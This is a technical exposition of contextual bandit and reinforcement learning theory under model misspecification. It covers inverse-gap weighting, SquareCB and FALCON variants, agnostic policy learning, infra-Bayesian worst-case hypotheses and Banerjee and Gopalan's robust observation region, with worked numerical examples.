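LinUCB can lose 0.5 per round however small the model's error is. Other algorithms for contextual bandits have a guarantee that weakens gradually as the error grows. With K actions, if the best model in the class is within ε of the truth everywhere, they lose at most about ε√K more per round than they would under realizability (ε = 0). The guarantee holds for almost any model class, but it is useful mainly when there are few actions. These algorithms choose actions by a rule that Abe and Long published in 1999.

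### Inverse-gap weighting

FALCON+ chooses actions by inverse-gap weighting in the step-function simulations. The rule gives each action other than the one with the highest predicted reward a probability of 1/(K + γ × predicted shortfall), where K is the number of actions and the shortfall is how far the action's predicted reward falls below the highest. The action with the highest predicted reward gets the remaining probability. With γ = 0 the learner picks all actions equally often, and a large γ makes it almost greedy.

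Suppose a page has three articles, with predicted click rates of 6%, 5% and 2%, and γ is 100.

| Predicted click rate | Shortfall | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0 | the remainder | 61% |
| 5% | 0.01 | 1/(3 + 1) | 25% |
| 2% | 0.04 | 1/(3 + 4) | 14% |

The system then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.70 falls between 0.61 and 0.86, so the visitor sees the second article. With γ = 10,000, the probabilities would be 98.8%, 1.0% and 0.2%, and she would see the first article with the same draw.

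If the predictions are right, exploring loses few clicks. Each action other than the one with the highest predicted reward adds its shortfall times its probability to the expected loss, and this product is always less than 1/γ. In this example, the expected loss totals 0.008 clicks per visit.

The harder case is an action that looks bad but is really the best. Let s be its predicted shortfall, u the amount by which the model underestimates it, and p the probability that the learner takes it. If the other predictions are right, showing the favourite instead costs u − s. The rule makes s equal to (1/p − K)/γ, and u is never more than γpu²/4 + 1/(γp), so

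u − s ≤ γpu²/4 + K/γ.

The terms in 1/p cancel. The learner takes an action rarely only if its predicted shortfall is large. Such an action can be the best only if the model badly underestimates its value, and then even a few observations of it reveal a large squared error.

Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, account for errors in the other predictions as well and prove that in every round

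expected loss ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/4) × (expected squared error of the prediction for the chosen action).

This inequality holds for any predictions. Realizability affects only the size of the squared errors, whereas LinUCB's proof requires a confidence set that contains the true parameters. If a finite class F contains the true function, a good regression method keeps the total squared error over T rounds to about log|F|, where |F| is the number of functions in the class. The best γ then gives regret of order √(KT log|F|).

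Regressor Elimination had already achieved this rate, but it has to go through every function in F. SquareCB, Foster and Rakhlin's algorithm, only needs a regression method that updates its predictions after each round, and it works even if an adversary chooses the contexts. FALCON needs only ordinary regression on stored data, which is a weaker requirement, but it assumes that contexts are independent draws from one distribution. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020), in *Bypassing the Monster*, prove that FALCON achieves the same rate while refitting only about log T times, or about 20 times in a million rounds when epochs double in length.

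A large suboptimality gap doesn't always improve this rate. Foster and Rakhlin construct classes of at most √(2T) functions, with two actions, no noise and a gap of 1/4 in every context. For these classes, every algorithm has expected regret of at least √T/16 on some realizable problem.

### The price of a wrong model

Now suppose that the best function in F is off by up to ε. The inequality for each round still holds, but the total squared error can rise from about log|F| to about log|F| + ε²T. Balancing the two terms again gives regret of order √(KT(log|F| + ε²T)), which is at most

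√(KT log|F|) + εT√K.

Foster and Rakhlin prove a bound of this form with a constant of 5 on the second term. It limits the loss relative to any policy, including policies the class can't express. The factor √K takes the place of the √d in the bound for linear bandits.

The bound is of little use when rewards are small. With twenty articles and an ε of 1.5 percentage points, the second term allows a loss of 6.7 points per visit even without the constant, more than the click rate of any article in the earlier examples.

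The two terms are equal when T = log|F|/ε², whatever the number of actions. With log|F| = 10 (about 22,000 functions) and ε = 0.05, this happens after about 4,000 rounds, ignoring constants. With three actions, each term is then about 346. After 400,000 rounds, the first term is about 3,460 and the second is about 34,600, so nearly all the regret the bound allows comes from the model's error, which more data won't reduce.

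A larger class could reduce it, but the learner would take longer to find a good function. The table compares the class above with one that has log|F| = 1,000 and ε = 0.005. The entries are bounds on average loss per round, divided by √K and without constants.

| Rounds | Small class, ε = 0.05 | Large class, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.100 | 0.505 |
| 400,000 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 40 million | 0.051 | 0.010 |

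The cruder model is therefore better for a small website, while the richer one is better for a site with tens of millions of visits. This is the bias–variance trade-off from statistics.

Krishnamurthy and Athey (2021), in *Optimal Model Selection in Contextual Bandits with Many Classes via Offline Oracles*, conclude that a learner should change classes over time. Their algorithm, Mod-IGW, uses a standard model-selection method for regression to choose a class in each epoch, and adjusts its exploration to match. This method tends to pick simple classes early and richer ones later. They prove that simpler classes improve the guarantee in early rounds, even for a learner that knows which class is realizable. The classes used early need not be realizable, but they still assume that at least one of the available classes is.

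### Averaging the error over contexts

Uniform error can be large even when a model is accurate for almost every reader. Suppose a model is exact for all readers except one in 10,000, for whom it is off by 0.5. Then ε is 0.5, and with log|F| = 10 the error term dominates the bound after only 40 rounds.

Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, use an average error instead. For contexts x₁, …, x_T it is

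min over f in F of √( (1/T) · Σ max over actions a of (f(xₜ, a) − f₀(xₜ, a))² ),

where f₀ is the true reward function. In the example this is 0.5 × √(1/10,000) = 0.005, which moves the crossover to 400,000 rounds. The average error is never larger than the uniform error, and it can replace ε in the regret bound.

The definition averages the model's error over contexts but uses the largest error over actions within each context. Averaging over actions too would be a mistake, because in the needle problem even a useless model has a tiny root mean squared error. If the context and the available actions never change, the error as defined here equals the uniform error.

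Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a slightly different version in their work on Safe-FALCON. They define

B = max over policies p of min over f in F of E[(f(x, a) − f₀(x, a))²],

where the actions a come from the policy p, and take √B as the average error. The policies are those that depend on the context only through the predictions of some model in F. Each policy gets the function that best fits its own data, so B measures how badly the class can fit the data from any policy that the learner might follow. For the step function, both versions of the average error are 0.25, half the uniform error.

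### When the learner doesn't know the error

To get these bounds, SquareCB has to set γ using ε. If the class is realizable, γ should keep growing with the number of rounds. Otherwise it should level off at about √K/ε, which is about 35 for three actions and ε = 0.05. If γ were set as though the class were realizable when it isn't, it would reach about 346 after 400,000 rounds, and SquareCB would explore about a tenth as much as it should.

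Foster and colleagues point out that it doesn't seem possible to estimate ε without knowing the true rewards. For example, if each reader visits once and either clicks or doesn't, a wrong prediction may be due to chance or to a flaw in the model.

However, a rough guess is good enough, because a guess that is wrong by a factor of c in either direction increases the error term in the bound by at most a factor of c. Foster and colleagues therefore run about log T copies of the algorithm, with guesses of 1/e, 1/e², 1/e³ and so on. For a million rounds this means 13 copies, and if the true error is 0.05, the third copy's guess is almost exactly right. A master algorithm, itself a bandit learner, treats the copies as its arms. In each round it picks a copy at random, which chooses the action and is the only copy to learn from the reward.

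A copy needs data to learn, so if the master rarely picks a promising copy, that copy improves slowly, looks bad and may get even less data. When the master's probability of picking a copy falls as low as 1/ρ, the estimation term in that copy's regret bound can grow by a factor of √ρ. Foster and colleagues use a master whose regret bound contains a negative term that cancels this growth. The factor √ρ affects only the estimation term, so tuning the master doesn't require knowing ε.

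The final bound has the same error term as if the learner had known the average error, and its estimation term is larger by a factor of only √(log T). The method also extends to infinitely many actions described by d features, with √d in place of √K. This solved the problem of adapting to an unknown ε when the available actions change from round to round, which Lattimore and colleagues left open in 2019.

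Safe-FALCON uses no master algorithm. It starts as FALCON+, and after each epoch it calculates a lower confidence bound on the average reward of the policy it has just used. If epoch 12 has 4,096 rounds and an average reward of 0.70, the bound is about 0.67 at a confidence setting of 0.05. Safe-FALCON keeps track of the highest such bound so far. At regular points it checks whether its total reward has fallen below what this bound implies, after allowing for noise and for the reward normally lost while learning. If so, it returns permanently to the policy with the highest bound.

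The proof considers two cases. With high probability, the check fails only after the model's error has begun to dominate, and by then the learner has already used a policy that loses at most about √(KB) per round. If the check never fails, rewards have stayed high enough to keep regret within the same limit. The learner therefore needs to check only whether its rewards have dropped and doesn't have to determine whether its model is wrong.

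Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested a version of Safe-FALCON on the step function. It detected the problem some time after epoch 12, and its regret didn't rise afterwards as FALCON+'s had. But each run then kept one fixed policy, so its regret per round stayed constant no matter how much data arrived. The check in the proof is also very lenient. With three actions and an estimation error of 10/n after an epoch of n rounds, its allowance for reward lost while learning exceeds the maximum reward of 1 per round until n reaches about 12,000.

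Epsilon-FALCON tries to prevent the bad fit in the first place. In each epoch it does the following.

1. It takes random actions in a fixed share s of the rounds and uses inverse-gap weighting in the rest.
2. It keeps only the models that fit the random data almost as well as the best model does.
3. Among these, it chooses the model that best fits the remaining data and uses it in the next epoch.

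In the step-function example, the second step rules out the flat line that made FALCON+ take action 1 everywhere, because the random data include many cases where action 1 earns nothing.

This protection can add a lot of regret. Let b be the mean squared error of the class's best fit to random data. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove a regret bound with an extra term of order KT√(b/√s) + sT, so a larger share s of random choices gives better protection but adds more regret from those choices. The best s is of order K^(4/5)·b^(2/5), which makes the extra loss per round of the same order. For two actions and a root mean squared error of 0.05, this is 0.16, compared with 0.07 for Safe-FALCON if its average error is the same. The learner must also know b to choose this s, and the proof requires a convex class, in which any weighted average of two models is also a model.

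| Method | Regression it needs | Must know the error? | Extra loss per round, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SquareCB | online, every round | yes | ε√K |
| Master with copies of SquareCB | online, for each copy | no | average error × √K |
| Safe-FALCON | ordinary, once per epoch | no | average error × √K |
| Epsilon-FALCON | constrained, once per epoch | yes, for the best s | K^(4/5)·b^(2/5) |

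*Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) extends the guarantee to very large sets of actions by generalising FALCON. One version compares the learner only with policies that spread their choices widely. With a million articles, for example, the comparison might include only policies that never choose an article with more than 100 times its probability under a uniform choice. The factor √K then drops from 1,000 to 10. The bound uses the uniform error, which must still be known to choose γ.

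For linear bandits whose contexts come from a distribution, not knowing ε weakens the guarantee relatively little. *Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) gives an algorithm for independent contexts whose error term grows by a factor of log T, about 14 for a million rounds, when ε is unknown. Buyukkalayci and colleagues find the same when each context depends on the previous one. The master algorithm avoids this factor. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) uses a master for linear bandits whose parameters drift, and leaves open whether a single learner could adapt to the unknown error instead.

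### Whether linear regret is acceptable

Algorithms of this type cannot avoid the factor √K. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that for any K ≥ 2 and any average error up to 1/√(2K), there is a problem on which every policy that depends on the context only through a model in the class loses at least order √(KB) per round. Mixing such policies doesn't help. The result covers greedy choice, ε-greedy, inverse-gap weighting and Thompson sampling, which draws a model at random from the learner's current beliefs and acts on it. The argument is only informal for algorithms like LinUCB, because their choices can also depend on their confidence widths.

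An invented example shows where the factor comes from. A page has four articles and four equally common kinds of reader. Each kind only ever clicks on one article, which is different for each kind, and does so 40% of the time it is shown. The model doesn't include the kind of reader, so its best prediction is 10% for every article, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.17. Any policy based on this model gets 0.1 clicks per visit when 0.4 is possible. The loss of 0.3 is √3 times the error. With K articles, the factor is √(K − 1).

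The main objection to all these guarantees is that the error term grows linearly with T, so they don't ensure sublinear regret unless the model is exactly right. Krishnamurthy and colleagues admit that their result "may look rather weak" for this reason. They reply that their benchmark is the best action in every context, whether or not the class can express that choice. By this standard, any method with a restricted set of policies can have linear regret. In the example with four kinds of reader, an agnostic learner could have zero regret against the best policy in its own set and still lose 0.3 clicks per visit.

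Changing the objective can also shrink the error term. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* studies a learner that is penalized for moving away from a reference policy. If the learner is given ε, the error term in its regret grows like ε²T instead of εT. For ε = 0.05, that is 0.0025 per round instead of 0.05, ignoring other factors. The penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with the rewards, so a small prediction error shifts the learner's probabilities only slightly. But this regret includes the penalty, so it doesn't measure lost reward alone.

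The regret term εT does no harm if the learner can make ε small enough. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* divides time into blocks and treats the drift within each block as model error. Shorter blocks have less drift but leave less time to learn. Ignoring the number of features, blocks of L rounds give total regret of about T/√L + LP, where P is the total drift. With a million rounds and P = 1, regret is lowest with blocks of about 6,300 rounds, at about 19,000 in total, or 0.019 per round. *An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction* (2025) similarly turns a harder bandit problem into a slightly misspecified one. Its error shrinks like 1/√T, so εT grows only like √T.

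A website with a fixed set of features can't reduce its error this way, and the reply about the standard of comparison doesn't cover every case. In the step-function problem, a pair of straight lines produces the optimal policy, so the class doesn't force any loss. But with two actions and an average error of 0.25, the error term allows a loss of 0.35 per round, more than the 0.25 that a learner loses by taking action 1 everywhere. A guarantee of sublinear regret against the best policy that straight lines can produce would be much stronger here, because the average loss would have to go to zero.

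## Methods that do without a true model in the class

For the step function, an algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against the best policy that straight lines produce. Two lines cross at most once, so a policy that picks the action whose line predicts the higher reward takes one action below some cutoff and the other above it. If we round the cutoffs to hundredths, there are only 200 such policies, and the learner can compare them directly without measuring how well any line fits the rewards.

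Agnostic algorithms do not need a true model in the class. They start with a set of policies Π and try to match the best policy in it. *Taming the Monster* (Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2014) gives an algorithm whose regret against that policy, over T rounds with K actions, is of order √(KT log|Π|), up to a logarithm of T. The algorithm assumes that each round's context and rewards are drawn from the same distribution, independently of other rounds, but nothing about how rewards depend on contexts. With 200 policies, two actions and a million rounds, the bound is about 3,300, or 0.003 per round, ignoring constants and the extra logarithm. On the same problem, the guarantee for regression-based algorithms allowed a loss of 0.35 per round.

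### Scoring a policy without following it

The learner has to compare 200 policies while following only one at a time. It does this by importance weighting, which divides each reward by the learner's probability of choosing the action that earned it.

Suppose the news page has 1,000 readers, half aged 20 and half aged 40, and shows each reader article A with probability 0.8 or article B with probability 0.2. As before, A's click rate is 2% for 20-year-olds and 6% for 40-year-olds, and B's is 3% for everyone.

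| Reader's age | Article shown | Probability | Visits | Clicks | Clicks ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | 0.8 | 400 | 8 | 10 |
| 20 | B | 0.2 | 100 | 3 | 15 |
| 40 | A | 0.8 | 400 | 24 | 30 |
| 40 | B | 0.2 | 100 | 3 | 15 |

To score a policy, the learner adds up the last column over the rows that match the policy's choices and divides by 1,000. Showing everyone A scores 40/1,000, or 4%. Showing B to the 20-year-olds and A to the 40-year-olds scores 4.5%. Unweighted clicks would rank the two policies in the wrong order, with 32 for the first and 27 for the second, because the page showed A more often.

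These scores are correct on average whatever the rewards look like. If a reader clicks on B at rate r when shown it, and the learner shows it with probability p, the weighted click averages p × r/p = r. The learner only needs a record of the probabilities it used, and one log is enough to score every policy in Π.

The disadvantage is that the scores are noisy when an action is rarely chosen. If the page had shown B with probability 0.01, each click on B would count as 100, and one extra click in 1,000 visits would raise the score of always showing B by 10 percentage points. The learner therefore has to give a reasonable probability to every action that a promising policy might take.

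### The cost of searching through policies

In each round, Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm draws a policy at random from a weighted mixture and follows it, with a small amount of extra randomness. It updates the mixture from time to time so that two conditions hold:

1. The average estimated regret of the policies in the mixture is small.
2. For every policy in Π, the average of 1/(probability of that policy's action) is at most 2K plus an allowance that grows with the policy's estimated regret.

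Scores are accurate for policies that look good but can stay noisy for those that look bad. ε-greedy explores all actions equally. Its regret bound is of order (K log|Π|)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), or about 22,000 in the example with 200 policies.

The second condition applies to every policy in Π, and a realistic set may contain far too many to check individually. In 2011, Dudík and colleagues avoided checking each one by assuming a search routine that takes a list of contexts, with a reward for every action, and returns the policy in Π with the highest total. But their algorithm could call this routine about T⁵ times per round, or 10³⁰ times per round when T is a million. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm needs only about √(KT/log|Π|) calls over all T rounds, or roughly 600 in the example, again ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that some problems require a mixture of about that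 many policies to satisfy the second condition, so this approach leaves little room to reduce the number of calls further.

The remaining difficulty is the search routine. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who devised the step-function example, point out that finding the exact best policy is generally intractable, so implementations rely on heuristics. They know of no regret guarantee for Online Cover, the simplified version that Agarwal and colleagues used in their experiments. FALCON avoids the search because, as Simchi-Levi and Xu show, its formula for the action probabilities automatically satisfies similar conditions under realizability.

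### What the best policy in the set can miss

The three age groups show what an agnostic learner gains and gives up. Suppose the groups are equally common, B's click rate is 5% in each, and A's rates are 2%, 6% and 4%.

| How the page chooses | Age 20 | Age 40 | Age 60 | Average click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice under the best line for A | B | B | A | 4.67% |
| Best policy with one cutoff in age | B | A | A | 5.00% |
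| Best article for every age | B | A | B | 5.33% |

An agnostic learner whose policy set contains the cutoff policies approaches a click rate of 5%. Straight lines can produce both its policy and the greedy policy under the best-fitting line, but the learner does better because it selects a policy by the clicks it earns rather than by how well a line fits the data. Its click rate still stays a third of a percentage point below the best possible rate.

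A larger policy set Π is more likely to contain a good policy, and enlarging it raises the regret bound only modestly. Squaring the number of policies doubles log|Π|, which raises the bound by about 40%. If no policy in Π is any good, though, the guarantee is of little use, and the problem can't be detected from the learner's regret, which is measured against the best policy in Π.

### Agnostic learning in sequence

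In an MDP, a good policy can be simple even when its value function is very complicated. Gene Li's thesis, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, also points out that taking the greedy policy for each function in a class of value functions gives a set of policies no larger than that class. The reverse conversion isn't possible in general, so learning from a set of policies assumes less than learning from a class of value functions.

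Importance weighting becomes much noisier when an episode has many steps, because an episode counts towards a policy's score only if every action in it matches what the policy would have done. With two actions and 20 steps, randomly chosen actions all match a given policy's about once in a million episodes. The learner could instead test each policy separately, or learn about each state separately. In the worst case, no method does much better than the best of these three approaches.

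Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, use spanning capacity to explain why some sets of policies are easier to learn than others. The spanning capacity of a set Π is the number of state–action pairs that its policies can reach at a single step, maximized over steps and deterministic MDPs. For example, one set contains every policy that chooses action 1 in one particular state and action 0 everywhere else. There may be millions of these policies, but each takes action 1 at most once in an episode, so at step 20 they can reach at most 21 different pairs. The spanning capacity of linear policies grows exponentially with the number of steps.

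A large spanning capacity makes learning hard because the only reward may be at any one of the pairs. With a simulator, learning is easy when the capacity is small, because the learner can sample a tree of everything that would happen under all the policies in Π. The tree has at most H times as many branches as the spanning capacity, and the learner can use each tree to score every policy. For a million of the policies above, 20 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, this method needs about 580,000 samples, ignoring constants. Testing each policy separately would take about 100 million episodes.

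Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity is not enough for efficient learning. Jia and colleagues construct a problem in which each episode presents one of 2^(2H) combination locks, about a trillion when an episode has H = 20 steps. In some locks, the right sequence of actions raises the chance of a reward from 1/2 to 3/4. A simulator would let the learner return to the same lock and try another sequence, but a learner that only plays episodes almost never sees a lock twice. The number of episodes it needs can grow faster than any polynomial in the spanning capacity and H.

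Learning becomes efficient again if Π also has a sunflower structure. This means that there is a small core of policies, and any episode under another policy either could have come from a core policy or passes through one of a few special states. For the policies that take action 1 in only one state, a core of 21 policies is enough when H is 20. One always takes action 0, and each of the other 20 takes action 1 only at one particular step.

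Spanning capacity is a worst case over environments, and a real environment may be easier. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the learner can't always exploit this. In their problems, a single distribution over states covers everything the policies visit to within a factor of two, Π contains the optimal policy, and the learner has a full simulator. Even then, any deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from Π can need exponentially many samples.

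The difficulty is that the learner doesn't know the distribution that covers the states. An existing algorithm learns efficiently in such environments when given a class of value functions that contains Q⋆ and a weaker simulator that can only return to states the learner has already seen. The two results are compatible because the value functions for the hard problems form an enormous class. A realizable value class can thus guide exploration in a way that a set of policies can't. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari describe their theorem as a formal version of the folklore that "policy learning methods cannot explore".

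Giving the learner a good distribution of starting states doesn't solve the problem either if Π lacks the optimal policy. In one example, a quarter of the starts are in good states, a quarter are in states that normal play never reaches, and half are in bad states. The right sequence of actions earns 1 from the good states, 0 from the unreachable ones and 1/2 on average from the bad ones, or 1/2 overall. Any wrong sequence also earns 1/2 on average, so these rewards don't help the learner find the right one.

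If the learner can both start from such a distribution and return to earlier states, it can separate the good states from the unreachable ones by trying several actions in each. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari prove that this access is enough in Block MDPs, where a few hidden states produce a huge variety of observations. Their algorithm builds a small artificial MDP in which every policy in Π has nearly its true value, then picks the best policy there. It needs strong coverage from the starting distribution but makes no assumption about Π. Such access is realistic for games and simulated robots, but a hospital can't return a patient to last week's condition to try another treatment.

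### When the world is too big to be a hypothesis

Another approach keeps the models but changes what it means to believe one. A Bayesian learner is safe if its prior contains a grain of truth, meaning it gives the truth positive probability. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game who satisfy a condition like this eventually learn to predict one another.

If the true hypothesis has prior probability p, a Bayesian learner gives every sequence of observations at least p times its true probability. However long it learns, its total log-probability is therefore at most ln(1/p) below that of the true hypothesis, which is 6.9 for p = 1/1,000. If p is zero, there is no such limit, and the posterior can go wrong even in ordinary regression problems.

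In "Embedded Agency", Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent which is part of its world can't generally satisfy realizability. An agent with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states, while a world made up of that agent and one light switch can be in twice as many. A short rule can describe a very large world, as the laws of physics do, but the agent would still have to work out what the rule implies, including the results of its own calculations. Appel and Kosoy (2025) make the same point about learning algorithms in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, arguing that an exact model of the physical world would need an astronomical number of states and far more computation than the agent has.

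### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over that set.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces this rule with two urns of 100 balls. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the mix of red and black in the second is unknown. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn has a chosen colour. People usually value the two colours equally within each urn, but pay less for a bet on the second urn. No single probability of red explains this, because the red and black bets on an urn would have to be worth $100 in total, so two equal bets would be worth $50 each in either urn. If we allow every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6 and use the worst one for each bet, both bets on the second urn are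 worth $40.

Such a hypothesis can describe one part of the world exactly and leave the rest open. In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights without knowing whether residents will drive to the beach or the cinema. Suppose 100 residents go out each day, and the city can choose between two settings (the numbers are invented).

| Setting | Wait per driver to the beach | Wait per driver to the cinema | Worst total wait |
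|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the beach road | 10 seconds | 50 seconds | 5,000 seconds |
| Treat the roads equally | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 3,000 seconds |

The hypothesis fixes the total at 100 drivers but not their destinations, which may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves. The worst-case rule treats the roads equally, which guarantees a total wait of 3,000 seconds.

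The learner doesn't know in advance which hypotheses are true, so it still has to learn. Appel and Kosoy define its regret as

T × (highest reward per round that a true hypothesis guarantees for a fixed action) − (expected total reward).

This target is weaker than the best fixed action in hindsight, the usual standard when an opponent can choose the rewards. It was chosen because, for MDPs with this kind of uncertainty, regret against the best policy in hindsight can be exponential in the number of steps.

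The learning method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions lie outside the hypothesis's set. The market sets its odds to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit indefinitely. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total squared prediction error (in a standard measure of distance between distributions) is at most about 12 with 99% probability, which is close to what a Bayesian learner achieves when one of its hypotheses is exactly true.

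Another bettor bets that rewards will be lower than the market predicts. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 from some action, the real average is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so the bettor for that hypothesis makes no profit. Without the pessimistic bettor, the learner would keep overrating the action. This bettor profits from the error, which forces the market to correct it.

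For bandits whose sets depend linearly on unknown parameters, Appel and Kosoy prove regret of order √T, up to logarithms. For MDPs with S states, their bound is of order H√(S³KT) over T episodes, while an earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). With 10 states, two actions and 20 steps, and with rewards on the same scale, the new bound is lower only after about 20 million episodes, when both bounds equal an average loss of about 0.2 per episode. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve √T regret for these MDPs. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies the computational question for bandits.

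### What caution costs

These methods replace realizability with the weaker assumption that at least one of the sets contains the truth. A learner can always satisfy this assumption by including the hypothesis that anything might happen, but that hypothesis guarantees only the lowest possible reward.

Vague hypotheses can therefore lead to poor decisions. Suppose that 90 of the 100 drivers go to the beach every day. Favouring the beach road would make the total wait 1,400 seconds. A learner whose only hypothesis is that there are 100 drivers can keep treating the roads equally, which makes the total wait 3,000 seconds, and still have no regret by Appel and Kosoy's definition.

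If the learner also considers the sharper hypothesis that at least 80 drivers go to the beach, which is true here, it has to bring the average wait down to about 1,800 seconds or less. If that hypothesis were false, the 3,000-second guarantee would still hold in the long run. The class can also include ordinary models with exact probabilities, and if one of them is true, the learner eventually does as well as that model allows.

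If a model's prediction for each action can be off by up to ε, the worst-case rule subtracts ε from every prediction. This leaves the model's ranking of the actions unchanged, so the rule loses no reward compared with trusting the model. The reward it guarantees is at most 2ε below that of the truly best action. Finding the right model can still take about as many trials as there are actions, as in the needle problem.

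When actions have different error margins, a worst-case rule may not choose the one with the highest predicted reward. Suppose one action is certain to give 0.5, and the model predicts 0.6 for another, with a margin of 0.2. The rule values the second action at 0.4 and rejects it, which loses 0.1 per round if the prediction is correct. With a margin of 0.05, it would take the second action. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage on the worst-case criterion that such agents optimise, but that result doesn't measure how much they lose when the ordinary model is nearly right.

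Economists have a less abrupt version of the rule. Hansen and Sargent, who adapted methods from engineering to macroeconomics, start from one reference model p and consider every other distribution q, with a penalty for its distance from p. The value of an action is

min over q of (expected reward under q + λ × Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p).

A large λ means the decision maker mostly trusts the reference model. Suppose that, under p, an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise.

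| λ | Probability of reward under the worst q | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| unlimited | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When the alternative is a certain 0.5, the decision maker takes the risk only if λ is above about 1.23. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci extend the rule to a set of reference models by penalising the distance from q to the nearest one. When λ is infinite, only the models in the set matter, and the rule becomes the worst-case rule that Kosoy uses.

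Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing λ by checking whether the available data could distinguish the worst q from the reference model. After 100 trials of the action above, the observed frequency typically differs from the true probability by about 0.05. The data could therefore distinguish 0.36 from 0.60, so λ = 1 would guard against an error they would already have revealed. A gap as small as that between 0.58 and 0.60 would be hard to detect, so λ = 10 is reasonable caution. In a bandit, however, this test works only for actions the learner has tried often, and a learner that rejects an action out of caution stops collecting the data that could show the caution to be unnecessary.

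## Proofs that a badly wrong model can still find the best action

Agnostic and worst-case methods change the algorithm to handle a wrong model, but on some problems the ordinary algorithms already work. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that unmodified ε-greedy and LinUCB have sublinear regret on a large family of problems whose rewards can be arbitrarily far from linear. This doesn't contradict the worst-case proofs of linear regret, because the needle problem is outside that family.

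### Two actions and one coefficient

The paper's example has two actions with true average rewards of 20 and 3. The model has a single feature, which equals 3 for the first action and 1 for the second, so it predicts rewards of 3θ and θ. Matching the first reward requires θ ≈ 6.7 and matching the second requires θ = 3, so no single θ fits both.

Suppose there is no noise. After n₁ plays of action 1 and n₂ plays of action 2, the least-squares estimate is

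θ̂ = (9n₁ × 6.7 + n₂ × 3) / (9n₁ + n₂).

This is a weighted average of 6.7 and 3, so it lies between them whatever the learner has done so far. Any positive θ ranks action 1 first, so the greedy choice is always action 1, which is correct.

The uniform error here is 2.75 and the gap is 17, so the condition Δ > 2ε guarantees that the best linear model ranks the actions correctly. If the second reward is 18 instead of 3, the condition fails, because the uniform error rises to 8.5 and the gap shrinks to 2. The learner still picks action 1, because the estimate now lies between 6.7 and 18 and is therefore still positive. This holds even at θ = 18, where the learner would predict a reward of 54 for an action worth 20.

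With rewards of 18 and 20, the estimate of θ lies between 6 and 20 whatever the mix of data. Because the estimate is positive, the learner always picks action 1 and loses 2 per round, even with more data on action 2.

Rewards of 14 and 16 lead to the same loss. The uniform error is then 8.5 and the gap is 2, as they are for rewards of 20 and 18. So no rule based only on the uniform error and the gap can separate the problems this model solves from those it fails on.

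The success with rewards of 20 and 18 is also less impressive than it looks, because the model ranks action 1 first whenever both rewards are positive, so the data don't affect the choice. Adding a constant feature would remove the difficulty, since two coefficients can fit any two rewards. The example matters because the same reasoning works when there are many more actions than coefficients.

### The robust observation region

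Banerjee and Gopalan define the robust observation region of an action k as the set of possible lists of true rewards for which k is the best action and the least-squares fit to those rewards ranks k first under every possible mix of actions.

There are infinitely many mixes, but a finite test covers them all.

1. Choose d actions whose feature vectors are linearly independent, where d is the number of features.
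2. Solve for the coefficients that reproduce the true rewards of those d actions exactly.
3. Check that these coefficients rank action k above every other action.
4. Repeat this for every such set of d actions.

The rewards are in the region if and only if every check succeeds. In matrix terms, the test covers every invertible d-by-d submatrix of the feature table. It works because a 1996 result by Forsgren implies that every weighted least-squares fit is a weighted average of these exact fits. If several coefficient vectors all rank action k first, so does any weighted average of them.

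With one feature, the model has one exact fit to each action's reward. If the features are 3 and 1, the region of action 1 contains all rewards with μ₁ > μ₂ > 0, and the region of action 2 contains all rewards with μ₁ < μ₂ < 0. The reward pair μ₁ = 18, μ₂ = 20 is in neither region.

The test also explains why LinUCB got stuck in the two examples with features 1 and 2. With rewards of −1 and 1, the parameter values that fit each action's reward exactly are −1 and 0.5, which rank different actions first. With rewards of −1 and −0.5, the exact fits are −1 and −0.25, which both rank the wrong action first.

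If the rewards are exactly linear, all the exact fits are the same, so every realizable problem with a single best action passes the test. The needle problem fails it because fitting any d actions with zero reward gives coefficients of zero, which rank all the actions equally.

Adding a constant to every reward can change whether a problem passes. Subtracting 10 from the rewards 20 and 3 gives 10 and −7. The best action is the same and the gap is still 17, but the exact fits are now 3.3 and −7, which imply different best actions. A model with a constant feature doesn't have this weakness.

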